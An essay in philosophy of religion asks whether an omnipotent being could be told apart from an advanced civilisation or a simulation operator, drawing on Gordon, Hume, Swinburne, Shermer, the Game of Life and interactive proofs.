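Theologians who think that God is necessarily good must explain how God can be omnipotent but unable to do evil, which most humans can do. The usual answer is that omnipotence does not require being able to do the impossible, and it is impossible for God to do evil. Gordon develops an argument of Oppy's against this answer.

The argument uses two principles. According to Maximality, a being is not omnipotent if there could be something more powerful. According to Dominance, if you can do everything I can do and more, you are more powerful than I am. Gordon then imagines Über-God, who has all of God's abilities but can also act immorally, act irrationally and believe falsehoods. The argument runs:

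1. Suppose that God is omnipotent but cannot act immorally, act irrationally or believe falsehoods.
2. Über-God can do everything God can do, and these things as well.
3. By Dominance, Über-God is more powerful than God.
4. By Maximality, God is not omnipotent.
5. This contradicts the supposition in step 1.
6. Therefore an omnipotent being cannot lack these abilities.

One reply is that some abilities make you weaker. Gordon answers that the "ability" to be killed is a liability, because it is something that can happen to you and not something you do. A being that could do evil, but had perfect control over whether it did, would seem to have more power than one that could not do evil.

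According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erik Wielenberg thinks we should ask *why* a being cannot do something. If Hercules is strong enough to lift a stone of any weight, his failure to lift one that is too slippery to grip does not show that he lacks strength. Similarly, God's goodness might prevent God from doing evil even if God lacks no power. This is plausible, but it needs an account of what counts as lacking power, which Wielenberg does not supply.

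The argument is weakest at step 2. Über-God cannot literally do everything God can do, because only God can write God's autobiography. Gordon tries limiting the comparison to basic actions, which you do directly rather than by doing something else, such as moving a finger. But this gives the wrong result for Tip and Tap, who are shut in separate rooms. Tap can make every movement Tip can, and can also wiggle a toe in a way Tip cannot, so Tap has more basic abilities. Yet Tip is far more powerful, because Tip's room has switches for the lights, the heating and much else, while Tap's is bare. Gordon never finds a set of abilities that makes the comparison work, and calls the argument promising but not conclusive.

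Most of Tip's power comes from the switches. Most of a civilisation's power likewise comes from its technology, since its members may be able to do no more with their bare hands than we can.

### A mature civilisation compared with an omnipotent being

While repairing Dominance, Gordon distinguishes four dimensions of ability, most of which he illustrates with baseball pitchers. Range is what you can do, such as how many kinds of pitch you can throw. Reliability is how often you succeed. Robustness is how much of the circumstances can be held fixed while you still have the ability, so a pitcher who can throw a curveball in a high wind has a more robust ability than one who needs still air. Quality is how well you do it. One pitcher is more powerful than another if they are better on one dimension and at least as good on the others. A pitcher who can throw four kinds of pitch but succeeds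 only half the time need not be more powerful than one who can throw three and hardly ever fails.

The table compares a mature civilisation with an omnipotent being on these dimensions, taking omnipotence to include a will that always succeeds.

| Dimension | Mature civilisation | Omnipotent being |
|---|---|---|
| Range | At most what the laws of nature allow | Everything possible, with exceptions such as changing the past |
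| Reliability | Very high, but machines can break | Perfect |
| Robustness | Needs matter, energy, time and information, and no rival in the way | Needs nothing |
| Quality | Very high, within limits such as quantum uncertainty | Exactly what it willed |

The gap in reliability between advanced technology and omnipotence can become extremely small. If a machine fails once in a thousand attempts and has two equally reliable backups, all three will fail together only once in a billion attempts, as long as their failures are independent. More backups reduce the figure further but never to zero, and a single flaw in their common design could make them all fail. The gap in quality can also shrink without closing, since Deutsch counts a task as possible if it can be performed to any accuracy short of perfection.

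More backups do nothing for the gap in robustness. Thousands of flawless cures would not help the dying patient ten light years away.

How much more an omnipotent being could do than an advanced civilisation depends partly on whether the laws of nature are necessary, as necessitarians hold. If they are not, an omnipotent being could do things that no technology ever will. If they are, it could do only roughly what is physically possible, but unlike the civilisation, it would not be limited to what is reachable.

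The civilisation can also do a few things that the omnipotent being cannot. For example, it could discover that it has never been omnipotent. An omnipotent being could not discover this about itself, because nobody can come to know a falsehood. It would be odd to count this as an advantage for the civilisation, which is one more reason to think that Dominance cannot apply to every ability we can describe.

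### Could there be two omnipotent beings?

Two civilisations can both be mature even if each can thwart the other, but two omnipotent beings seem impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which one tries to move a feather, the other tries to keep it still, and neither has any effect. Neither is then omnipotent, because neither has the power to do what it is trying to do. If one succeeded, the other would still have failed and so would not be omnipotent.

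Omnipotence requires opportunity as well as ability, so it does not help to say that each being is able to move the feather but lacks the opportunity while the other is interfering. Another reply is that resisting an omnipotent being is impossible, so failing to do it is not a weakness. This reply has some force if omnipotence means only being able to do what is possible, but it has none on Pearce and Pruss's definition, which rules out a will that fails for any reason.

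A better reply is that two omnipotent beings might never disagree. Gordon argues that their wills could harmonise, making conflict impossible. In Richard Swinburne's account of the Christian Trinity, the three omnipotent persons are necessarily all-knowing and perfectly good, so they never disagree about facts or about what is right.

However, goodness and knowledge leave many choices open. Morality doesn't determine, for example, whether a feather should move. The encyclopedia also considers whether two omnipotent beings might be linked like entangled particles, whose measured properties always match however far apart they are. But some pairs of particles always give *opposite* results, so the same analogy would allow two omnipotent beings whose wills are always opposed.

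The argument about the feather, like Wolpert's proof about two devices that predict each other, assumes independence. It works only if any act of will by one being can occur together with any act of will by the other. Defenders of two omnipotent beings therefore have to deny that the beings are independent. That position is consistent, but they then have to explain what keeps the two wills from conflicting. If the explanation is that one follows the other, it is hard to see how the follower has perfect freedom of will.

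On Pearce's account, two beings could not both be omnipotent even if their wills always agreed. If one being's willing wholly grounds a result, nothing is left for the other's willing to ground.

### Working through means

A visitor who moves a mountain by technology has a causing will, like the golfer. After the visitor decides to move the mountain, a signal has to reach the machines, and the machines have to draw energy, push the rock and shed heat. Each step is a separate event that could go wrong. A more advanced visitor might need fewer steps and have faster machines and better backups, but any remaining step could still be interrupted.

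The visitor also did not choose the laws of nature that make the machines work. Engineers can find cleverer ways to exploit those laws, but everything they build still relies on them. Even someone who chose all the laws of a simulated world would depend on a computer that obeys laws they did not choose. Theists, by contrast, generally hold that God created the laws of nature and has complete control over them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* notes.

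This difference remains even when the results are the same. An omnipotent being and a mature civilisation could each put the mountain in the same place, but the civilisation would need fuel, time and a clear path, while the omnipotent being would only need to will it.

The difference matters more for the person whose ashes the wind scattered. No civilisation can bring that person back without the lost information about the brain. If bringing back that very person is possible at all, an omnipotent being would not need the information. According to Pearce and Pruss's formula, it would only have to will that the person live again.

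## Complete control of a simulated world

If the visitor ran our world as a computer simulation, they could move a mountain by changing some stored numbers. This would use no fuel and give off no heat in our world. To us, the visitor's will would seem to work as directly as an omnipotent being's, which makes this the hardest case in which to tell technology apart from omnipotence.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, called simulators "omnipotent", in quotation marks, because they could interfere in a simulated world even in ways that break its physical laws. He added that simulators may themselves be living in a simulation, in which case they answer to whoever runs it.

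In his book *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses whether a simulator would be a god. In Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he says that our simulator would be our creator and might be all-powerful and all-knowing about our universe, but might also be "a teenage hacker in the next universe up". *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God* quotes a passage from the book in which he says that even an all-good simulator would not be a god, because she would not be worthy of worship. His objection does not settle whether she would be omnipotent.

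### The Game of Life

A much simpler world makes the simulator's power easier to examine. The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It has an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change at once:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
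- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

In a row of three live cells with nothing else nearby, each end cell has one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells just above and below it have three each, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and one step later it is a row again.

In Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of five live cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. No effect can spread faster than one cell per step, which is the grid's equivalent of the speed of light. People have built working computers out of gliders and other patterns, so a large enough grid could run any program. If a program can be conscious, as Bostrom assumes, the grid could have inhabitants, and the game's rules would be their laws of physics.

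### What the person running it can do

The person running the program (the operator) can set any cell. They can make a live cell appear in an empty region, where the rules would never produce one. They can also respond to a change in one corner of the grid by changing a cell a million cells away before the next step. Within the grid, a signal from that corner would take at least a million steps to arrive.

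The operator can even draw patterns that no technology inside the grid could make. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, found a patch of 584 cells that can be present at one step only if it was already there at the step before. In suitable surroundings it lasts for ever, but a glider can destroy it, and then nothing in the grid can rebuild it. Inhabitants who knew the exact design still could not make one. In Deutsch's terms, building the patch is an impossible task, although the patch itself breaks no law.

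When the operator pauses the program, time stops for the inhabitants. Their next step will be the same whether it comes a microsecond or a century later. The operator can also change the rules. For example, if live cells needed exactly three live neighbours to survive, the row of three would vanish in two steps.

Restoring an earlier state is harder, because different grids can lead to the same next grid. For example, a grid with one live cell and a grid with none both lead to an empty grid. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, showed that working out even one step backwards can be as hard as any problem in NP. For infinite repeating patterns, no program can always tell whether a previous step exists. An operator who found a possible previous grid would not know whether it was the actual one.

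The operator therefore needs a record. One copy of a grid with a million cells on each side takes a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. They could instead save only the first grid and a list of their own changes, then rerun the simulation from the beginning, which takes less memory but more time. Without a record, they face much the same problem as the civilisation that wanted to rebuild a person from scattered ashes.

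### What the operator cannot do

The operator cannot make a cell both live and dead at the same step, because that is a contradiction.

The operator also has no general method for deciding whether a pattern would die out if left alone. A pattern can be a computer that destroys itself when its program halts, so such a method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This limits the operator's foresight more than their control, since they can make any pattern die out by clearing the grid. Bostrom calls simulators "omniscient" because they can monitor everything that happens, which does not require knowing everything that will happen.

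The host computer also limits how many steps they can run. If each cell took one operation per step, which is optimistic, El Capitan could run the million-by-million grid at 1.8 million steps a second. Some programs skip ahead by reusing results for recurring patterns, but this helps little with patterns that don't repeat. A pattern that keeps growing will eventually fill any real computer's memory.

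The host also limits the size of the simulated world. Chalmers told Nautilus that a finite universe probably could not simulate a copy of itself, though a universe with a trillion bits of complexity could simulate several universes with a billion bits each.

Bostrom's simulators save computing power by leaving out most of the physics. They simulate human brains in detail but fill in the microscopic world only when somebody looks at it. If someone notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene. Bostrom estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The inputs he lists multiply to about fifteen times as much, but even the upper end of that larger range would occupy his planet-sized computer, at 10⁴² operations a second, for only 15 millionths of a second. Simulators who work this way control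 everything the inhabitants observe, but much of the world the inhabitants believe in is not simulated.

### Power over a domain

A domain is anything with a definite set of possible states, such as a grid. We can say that an agent has complete power over a domain for n steps if the agent can make it go through any sequence of n states. By this definition, the operator of a simulation on a finite grid has complete power over the grid for as long as the computer lasts, because they can pause the program and redraw every cell at each step.

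Complete power over a small domain is easy to get. Anyone standing at a light switch has complete power over whether it is up or down, and anyone with squared paper, a pencil and a rubber has complete power over a small grid. McEar might have complete power over whether he is scratching his ear. So complete power over some domain is not a kind of omnipotence, since the domain may be tiny.

Complete control of a simulated world may still be power over something real. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, holds that if we live in a simulation, the objects around us are real. If he is right, someone who runs a simulation and deletes a city in it destroys a real city.

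The table shows how the definitions of omnipotence apply to the operator, first within the grid alone and then in the host world, which contains the operator and the computer.

| Omnipotence as | Over the grid | In the host world |
|---|---|---|
| Power over everything, even contradictions (Descartes) | No: no cell can be both live and dead | No |
| Power over everything free of contradiction (Aquinas) | Only for grids the computer can hold and runs it can finish | No: the operator cannot outrun light |
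| Power that no being could exceed | No inhabitant could exceed it, but someone with a larger computer could | No |
| Power to bring about whatever anyone could, given the same past and free choices (Flint and Freddoso) | Yes, if nobody else has better access to the computer | No: a neighbour may be able to lift more |
| A perfectly free will that cannot fail (Pearce and Pruss) | No: the computer can break | No |

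Flint and Freddoso's exception for free choices makes no difference in the grid, because the grid's earlier state determines everything that happens there, so no choice is free in their sense. The operator can therefore get an inhabitant to do anything an inhabitant could do, without overriding a free choice.

The operator does not meet Pearce and Pruss's definition of omnipotence even over the grid, because the operator's will only causes its results, as the golfer's does. A power cut could stop the decision to make a cell live from changing the memory chip. The live cell may be nothing more than a state of the chip, but that state is separate from the operator's will.

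Someone who only imagines a grid comes closer to having a will that cannot fail, since an imagined cell may be live just by being imagined that way. But few people could keep even a hundred cells in mind, and their attention would wander.

The inhabitants also depend on the host world. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that if we are in a simulation, there is a significant chance that it is small or brief. Our existence would then depend on facts about the host world that we could neither assess nor control. Unless the simulators control their own world, some of those facts would be beyond their control too.

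### Does restoring an earlier state change the past?

Suppose a stray glider kills an inhabitant at step 600. At step 1,000 the operator loads a copy saved at step 500, deletes the glider and restarts the program. When the grid reaches step 600 again, the inhabitant is alive, and the grid contains no trace of the death.

The second run is identical to the first up to step 500 and differs only afterwards. The first run still happened in the host world, and nothing the operator does later can alter that, so the operator has only seemed to change the inhabitants' past. There have now been two events called "step 600", one in each run. Similarly, recording a second football match over a tape of the first does not change who won the first.

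To describe what happened at step 600 without contradiction, we have to say which run we mean, and the runs differ only in when they happened in the host world. One could object that time for the inhabitants is just the step number, so "step 600" names a single moment whose facts have changed. But then the inhabitant both died and did not die at that moment, which is the same kind of contradiction as a cell that is both live and dead.

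If the inhabitants can suffer, rewinding the simulation does not undo pain they felt in the first run. Bostrom mentions a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil, in which simulators leave out all suffering and give people false memories of it. That would work only if they never simulated the suffering.

The operator cannot give a newly drawn pattern a past either. Some patterns, called orphans, cannot arise from any earlier grid, so even rerunning the world could not produce them. An orphan can exist only if it was there at the start or somebody put it there. One orphan has 57 live cells and fits in an 8-by-12 rectangle.

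### Changing the laws of one's own world

A simulator changes the laws of a world that runs on the simulator's computer. Some writers have wondered whether very advanced beings could change the laws of the world they live in.

In Nautilus' *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?*, the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf suggests that advanced life might have moved into dark matter, the unseen material that makes up about 27% of the universe's mass and energy, to escape exploding stars. Or it might have caused the acceleration in the universe's expansion that began about five billion years ago, so that the universe would cool faster and absorb more waste heat. Scharf mentions a hypothetical field that could drive the acceleration, but writes "Beats me" about how anyone would activate it. His boldest suggestion is that life might *be* the equations of physics. In a follow-up, Nautilus' *Will Alien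 Life Be Recognizable?* (2016), he calls the earlier piece an entirely speculative thought experiment.

The first two suggestions need not involve changing any law, since dark matter and new fields would presumably obey laws of their own. The third concerns the laws themselves, but Scharf offers no mechanism for it.

Stanisław Lem's "The New Cosmogony" is written as a Nobel lecture by a fictional physicist, Alfred Testa. *Stanisław Lem the Player* (2021) describes how Testa revives a forgotten thinker's explanation of why we hear nothing from other civilisations. In the story, the oldest civilisations reshaped physics long ago, and our laws of nature are the current state of a game between them. The limit on the speed of light helps stop newcomers from forming alliances. The story contains no physical model of how anyone could alter a law.

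If engineers built a dial that changed the speed of light, some deeper law would have to connect the dial to the speed of light. The speed of light would then be a setting they could change, but they would still be subject to the deeper law.

The Game of Life has a similar limit, because no pattern in the grid can change its rules. But Salo and Törmä note that the Game of Life can imitate any other two-dimensional world of the same general kind, by making large blocks of cells act as single cells. Its inhabitants could therefore build a region that seemed to follow different rules, although every cell in it still followed Conway's.

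### Making a universe in a laboratory

Creating a universe is less speculative than changing a law, because physicists have worked out a model of how it might happen. Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman (2018), in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes*, describe the process:

1. It starts with a tiny region of "false vacuum", where a field is stuck above its lowest energy, like a ball in a hollow partway down a hill.
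2. The region gets through the energy barrier by quantum tunnelling, although it does not have enough energy to get over it.
3. It expands very rapidly into new space of its own, joined to our universe by a tunnel called a wormhole. From our side it looks like a minute black hole.
4. The wormhole pinches shut, and the new universe is cut off from ours.

In one typical calculation, the starting region has a mass of about 10 kilograms, equivalent to the energy humanity uses in 13 hours. But its radius is about 10⁻²⁴ centimetres, roughly a hundred billion times smaller than a proton's.

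The tunnelling is essential because, according to *How to create a universe*, without quantum effects the process would have to begin with a singularity, a point where the known laws of physics break down, and nobody knows how to make one. Tunnelling could also be disastrous, because in another version of step 3 the region expands within our universe and consumes it.

Ansoldi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a suitable seed for a new universe, such as a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. They say it is debatable whether the next generation of accelerators could reach the energy needed, even if certain predictions of string theory are right. Physicists might also be unable to tell a new universe from an ordinary tiny black hole, although the two might give off radiation at different rates.

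*Can we live in a baby universe* (2025) presents a model in which baby universes form without a maker as the early universe cools. For a considerable range of the model's settings, the probability that we live in one is close to 1.

*Gauge It or Break It* (2026) discusses a conjecture that, in a universe with as many dimensions as ours, the laws of quantum gravity allow baby universes only one physical state. If that is right, it is hard to see how anyone who made a baby universe could choose what it was like.

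Even if the maker could choose how the new universe began, they would lose contact with it when the wormhole closed. They could not then pause, edit or observe it, so they would have less control over it than someone running the Game of Life on a laptop has over that simulation.

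## Whether an observer could tell the difference

The visitor might move a mountain overnight by using machines, by editing a simulation, or by willing it to move. People looking at the mountain the next morning would see the same thing in each case.

### Shermer's law

The science writer Michael Shermer thinks that nobody could tell a powerful enough alien from God. Shermer (2002), in *Shermer's Last Law*, adapts Clarke's remark about magic: "Any sufficiently advanced ETI is indistinguishable from God" (ETI is short for extraterrestrial intelligence). In steps, the argument is roughly this:

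1. Western religions describe God as all-knowing and all-powerful.
2. Any aliens we met would probably be far ahead of us, though their knowledge and power would still have limits.
3. We know so little and can do so little that we could not tell unlimited power from a very large amount of it.
4. So we could not tell such aliens from God.

Shermer supports step 2 by pointing out that technology develops much faster than living things evolve, and that space is so large and empty that we are very unlikely to meet anyone near our own level. As a rough calculation, if civilisations arise at random times over a billion years, the chance that a given one is less than a thousand years ahead of us is about one in a million.

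Shermer (2012), in *God, ET, and the Supernatural*, goes further and imagines technology improving for a million years as fast as computers do, with power doubling every year. Doubling could not continue that long, because starting from today's computers it would reach Gurses's limit for our entire causal patch in about 270 years. A civilisation a million years older than ours may therefore have stopped improving long ago. This barely weakens the argument, because a civilisation near the limits of physics would still be far enough ahead to baffle us.

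Step 3 is true only while the aliens keep succeeding. If they tried and failed to bring back the person whose ashes the wind scattered, we could tell that they were not omnipotent.

Shermer also concludes that the only God science could discover would be a natural being. A being that never affected our world would be unknowable, and one that answered prayers would have to move particles, which instruments could in principle detect. But the biologist Jerry Coyne points out in *Shermer and I disagree on the “supernatural”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012) that detecting the movement would not tell us whether its cause was natural. We cannot see electrons either, and we infer them from their effects. Coyne, an atheist, would provisionally accept a god if, for example, Jesus returned in front of reliable witnesses and healed amputees. He would drop the belief if aliens turned out to be responsible.

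If we cannot tell a very advanced alien from God, we have no more reason to conclude that the visitor is one than the other. Shermer prefers the alien because evolution could produce godlike beings given enough time. That is a reason to think aliens more likely before the visitor arrives, but the visitor's actions don't strengthen it. Coyne doubts that evolution could do so much in the few billion years available. This seems a weak reply, since evolution on Earth produced engineers in about four billion years, and engineers could develop the remaining powers through technology.

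### A difference that nobody can observe

Even if no observer could distinguish an advanced alien from God, the two might be quite different. Similarly, a kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms gives the same reading for a car battery and an anvil, even though the anvil is heavier.

In *The God Delusion*, the biologist Richard Dawkins writes that gods and godlike aliens differ "not in their properties but in their provenance" (quoted in *Evolving Gods and Richard Dawkins*, 2012). He thinks the aliens, however powerful they are now, must have evolved from something simpler.

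Theists can agree that origin matters and add that God has none. On a common view, God exists necessarily and is the source of everything else. O'Connor's *Is God's Necessity Necessary?* (2010) defends the idea of a personal and necessary cause of the universe. Triablogue's *little green men of gaps* (2016), a Christian reply to Shermer, objects that God exists apart from space and time and so is not part of the physical universe. If this is right, a civilisation could match every feat in the Bible and be no closer to being God, because it would still depend on God for its existence.

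This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a sufficiently advanced alien would *be* God. It doesn't help someone watching the visitor, because nobody can see that a being exists necessarily or that everything else depends on it. The visitor couldn't demonstrate that dependence by briefly ceasing to sustain the universe, because any observers would cease to exist too.

The theist's account also makes a display of power less decisive than some atheists suppose. Dawkins (2006) writes in *Why There Almost Certainly Is No God* that God could settle the matter at any moment with a spectacular demonstration. On the theist's account, the demonstration would be evidence of great power but would not show that the performer was the source of everything else.

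### Ten ounces on a scale

In *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State* (1748), David Hume argues that when we know a cause only by its effects, we should credit it only with the qualities needed to produce them. If one pan of a pair of scales is hidden and a ten-ounce body rises in the other, the hidden weight must be more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it is more than a hundred. Similarly, someone who saw a picture by the Greek painter Zeuxis could not tell from it that he was also a sculptor.

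By this rule, moving the mountain shows only that the visitor had enough power to move it. Hume returned to the scales in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, where the sceptic Philo argues that we have no grounds for inferring an infinite cause from the finite effects we see. Philo adds that the hidden weight might be several bodies instead of one, and the visitor might likewise represent a large team. Philo also imagines someone admiring a fine ship and then finding that its carpenter was "a stupid mechanic" who had copied a design improved over many generations. Like the carpenter, the visitor may have no idea how the machines work.

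Hume considers the objection that from one human footprint on a beach, we can infer another foot that left no visible trace. He answers that we can do this only because we already know a great deal about people. We have no such experience of gods or advanced aliens.

Taken literally, Hume's rule is too strict. If a man walks one mile on Monday and two on Thursday, we normally infer a general power to walk at least two miles on any day, rather than a separate power for each walk. Swinburne (2010) makes this point with a similar case in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*. But Hume is right that the feat itself sets only a lower bound on the power. Anything we infer beyond that depends on what we already believed about the sort of being that performed it.

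Immanuel Kant used the same kind of reasoning against the argument that the order of nature proves the existence of God. In *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant (1781) says the argument could prove at most an architect limited by the available materials, not a creator of those materials. He adds that words such as "very great" and "immeasurable" only compare a thing with the observer, so they may reflect the observer's smallness as much as the thing's greatness.

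This counts against a milder version of Shermer's law. In the Scientific American article *Advanced Extraterrestrials as an Approximation to God*, the astronomer Avi Loeb writes that members of a civilisation billions of years old would look to us like "a pretty good approximation to God". We can't say how good the approximation is, because no amount of energy would make a civilisation omnipotent.

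In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant bases belief in an all-powerful will on morality rather than observation. He argues that we have a duty to work for a world in which people are as happy as they deserve to be, and that we can hope to succeed only if such a will exists. Even if he is right, this gives us no reason to think that the visitor is that all-powerful being.

### Is unlimited power the simpler explanation?

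Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, replies to Hume that when two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists prefer the simpler one. Measurements of gravity would also fit a force that weakened with a power of distance very slightly above two, but scientists assume that the power is exactly two.

Swinburne thinks unlimited power is simpler in the same way. Internet Infidels' *Revisiting Infinity* quotes him comparing it to zero mass or infinite speed, which he considers simpler than a mass of 0.34127 units or a speed of 301,000 kilometres per second. He says a finite limit "cries out for an explanation" of why it falls where it does. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Gwiazda on Swinburne Principle P* (2010) notes that much depends on this principle, because it lets Swinburne dismiss the limited gods in Hume's objections as very unlikely.

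The principle is less convincing when the rival is a civilisation. Its members and machines obey the laws of physics, which already explains why its power is limited, so nobody has to assume a special limit.

People have also wrongly guessed that a quantity was infinite. Descartes thought light travelled instantaneously, but in 1676 the astronomer Ole Rømer showed from the timing of eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons that it takes time to arrive. Swinburne could fairly reply that evidence always outweighs simplicity, and that Rømer had evidence. His example of the walker is a bigger problem for him. We infer that the man can walk *at least* two miles a day, and nobody concludes that he can walk for ever. Swinburne could say that this is because we know people get tired, but then the conclusion depends on our background knowledge, as Hume said.

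Langtry (2011) argues in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism* that Swinburne's main argument from limitless power is much weaker than Swinburne seems to think, but does not decide whether theism is simple. Even if Swinburne is right about which hypothesis is simpler, we would still need to know how much more probable its simplicity makes it.

### A worked example

Suppose the observer can set tests of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, each harder than the last. An omnipotent visitor would pass them all. The visitor might instead be one of a series of limited beings, F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, where Fₙ can pass only the tests up to size n.

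Before any test, the observer gives omnipotence a probability of 1%. The observer divides the other 99% among the rivals, making each half as likely as the one before, so Fₙ gets 0.99 × 2⁻ⁿ. F₁ starts with 49.5%, F₂ with 24.75%, and F₁₀ with about 0.1%.

The visitor then passes test 10. This rules out F₁ to F₉ and leaves omnipotence, F₁₀ and everything above it. The surviving rivals started with a combined probability of

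0.99 × (2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + …) = 0.99 / 512 ≈ 0.0019.

Bayes's rule says to keep the survivors in proportion and scale them up until they add to 1. The probability of omnipotence is now

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0019) ≈ 84%.

Suppose the observer starts with the same 1% for omnipotence but divides the rest in proportion to 1/n², which makes large finite powers more probable. F₁₀ and above then start with a combined probability of about 6.3%, and passing test 10 raises the probability of omnipotence only to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.063), or about 14%.

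| Largest test passed | Probability of omnipotence, rivals in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ | Probability of omnipotence, rivals in proportion to 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 84% | 14% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 24% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 62% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 94% |

Anyone who accepts Shermer's claim that aliens would probably be far ahead of us should give more weight to the possibility that a seemingly omnipotent being is only very powerful, and so be slower to believe it is omnipotent.

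Passing test 10 is no evidence for omnipotence over F₁₀, because both would pass. This is Hume's point about the scales. In the 2⁻ⁿ version, the observer thinks omnipotence is about ten times as likely as F₁₀ both before and after the test. Swinburne's argument, if it works, affects the starting probabilities.

If the observer cannot set or check anything harder than test 10, the probability stays at 84% or 14%. Repeating test 10 a thousand times would not change it, since every remaining candidate would pass each time.

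Harder tests of the same kind may not be enough either. One rival hypothesis is that the agent can lift any weight but cannot cure a cold. If this hypothesis and omnipotence both start at a probability of 1%, tests of lifting alone can never raise the probability of omnipotence above 50%.

One clear failure, on the other hand, refutes the claim. If the visitor tries test 11 and fails, the probability of omnipotence falls to zero, however many earlier tests the visitor passed. Declining to take a test does not count as a failure, and on most definitions of omnipotence neither does being unable to draw a round square.

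Some encounters would give the observer no evidence of superior powers. In *Superior Beings* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams used game theory to ask how we could recognise a superior being. He studied games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four possible outcomes. In 57 of these games, no outcome is best for both players. He found that the superior being's special powers are ineffective in 31 of the 57, so a human opponent might never notice them.

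### What a weak observer can check

People can often check answers they could not have found. Anyone can confirm with a few lines of arithmetic that Alpöge's map refutes the Jacobian conjecture. An observer who can ask questions can check much more.

Suppose you are colour-blind and have two balls that look identical. A visitor says that one is red and the other green. You hold up one ball, put both behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then hold one up again and ask whether you swapped. If the visitor sees no difference, they can only guess, and will be right about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So if the visitor gets 20 in a row right, you can be almost certain that the balls differ, though you still can't see how.

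This is a simple interactive proof, in which a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier by answering unpredictable questions. The same idea works for calculations. Take the formula x + 2y + xy, and add up its values for the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, but suppose the visitor claims that it is 8. The observer can catch the lie without adding up the cases:

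1. The observer asks for the formula in x that results from adding the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The honest answer is 3x + 2, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7. To get 8, the visitor has to lie, and says 4x + 2.
2. The observer picks a random number for x, say 10. The visitor's formula gives 42, so the visitor now has to defend 42. The true figure is 32.
3. The observer asks for the formula in y when x is 10. The honest answer is 10 + 12y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32. To get 42, the visitor says 15 + 12y.
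4. The observer picks a random number for y, say 7. The visitor's formula gives 99. The observer puts x = 10 and y = 7 into the original formula, gets 94, and knows that the visitor lied.

The method works because two different straight lines cross at most once. A false formula therefore agrees with the true one for at most one value of x, and the observer is unlikely to pick that value. Each lie forces the visitor to tell another, until the observer can check one directly.

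This is more work than adding up the cases when there are only four, but 100 variables give about 10³⁰ cases and still need only 100 rounds. Practical versions keep the numbers small by using remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime is about 10¹⁸ and no variable appears squared or to a higher power, a liar's chance of escaping detection is at most one in 10¹⁶.

In 1990 Adi Shamir used this method, which other computer scientists had just developed, to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE, which says that two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP contains the questions for which an interactive proof can convince a verifier whose time is limited to some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One question in this class is whether the player to move can force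 a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Working this out could take far longer than the age of the universe, but the visitor could convince us of the answer in a reasonable time.

Two provers can convince a verifier of even more, because the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that MIP* = RE. MIP* covers questions for which several provers can convince the verifier if they share entangled particles but cannot communicate. RE covers questions for which a computer would eventually confirm every "yes", such as whether a given program halts. Two provers could therefore convince us that a program halts. The time this took would depend on the length of the program, even if running it would take longer than the universe will last. They could not always convince us that a program never halts.

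The observer has to keep the provers apart, or they can agree on a false story. The observer could put them in distant rooms and demand answers before light could travel between them, but a visitor who could outrun light, or be in both rooms at once, would defeat this precaution. So the test works only on provers who lack a power that an omnipotent being would presumably have. With a single prover, the observer's choices must be unpredictable. A visitor who knew that the observer would pick 10 could choose a false formula that gave the right value at 10.

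When these conditions hold, the observer learns that the answer is correct, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and is trying to cheat. The observer also gets a lower bound on power, because somebody must have been able to find the answer. That may not have been the visitor, who could have copied it like Hume's carpenter. No interactive proof shows that the prover's power is unlimited, because each one settles a question of finite length, which a large enough finite machine could have answered. For any list of tests that an observer could carry out, we can imagine a being like McEar who can pass exactly those tests and do nothing else.

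A feat that broke a known law of physics would be more impressive. No civilisation limited to the physics we know could fetch an object from a planet ten light years away in an afternoon, but one that knew more physics might. In NHPR's *Of Alien Intelligence, The Supernatural And Divinity*, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser points out that since we don't know all the laws of nature, something we now call supernatural may turn out to be natural. The visitor might also be running a simulation that we live in.

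### When the visitor controls the evidence

All these tests depend on observers being able to trust their own senses and memories. A visitor who can cure the dying by touch can evidently rearrange living cells, and may be able to change what an observer perceives or remembers by rearranging cells in the observer's brain.

Making people believe that a mountain has moved might be much easier than moving it. Lifting a ten-billion-tonne mountain by one kilometre takes about 10¹⁷ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 1.7 million joules a day. If deceiving a brain took as much energy as the brain itself uses, deceiving a million people for a day would take about 1/60,000 of the energy needed to lift the mountain.

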